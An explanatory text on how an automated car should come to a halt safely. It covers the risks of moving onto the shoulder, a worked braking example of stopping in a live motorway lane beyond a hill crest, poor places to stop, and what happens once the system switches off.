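Moving onto the shoulder is risky because another vehicle may already be using it. If the car detects nothing behind it, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors, at either 80 km/h or the car's own speed plus 40 km/h, whichever is lower. The car may move over only if that vehicle would have room to respond.

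Stopping in a live motorway lane can be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop. Suppose a car stops beyond the crest of a hill, and a driver following at 110 km/h first sees it from 100 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to brake, she travels 46 metres before she starts slowing down. Braking at 6 metres per second squared over the remaining 54 metres, she hits the car at about 61 km/h. If she is supervising partial automation, she may respond even later, as the BlueCruise crashes with stopped vehicles suggest.

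Tunnels, level crossings and fire station exits are also poor places to stop. One stationary car can block others at a junction, as happened in the San Francisco blackout. A car that can still sense its surroundings and steer should therefore continue slowly to a safer place if one is close. A car that has lost its sensors or steering may have to stop where it is.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and nobody can reactivate it without restarting the engine. Someone then has to drive the car away by hand. If the driver is unconscious, the car stays where it stopped until help arrives.
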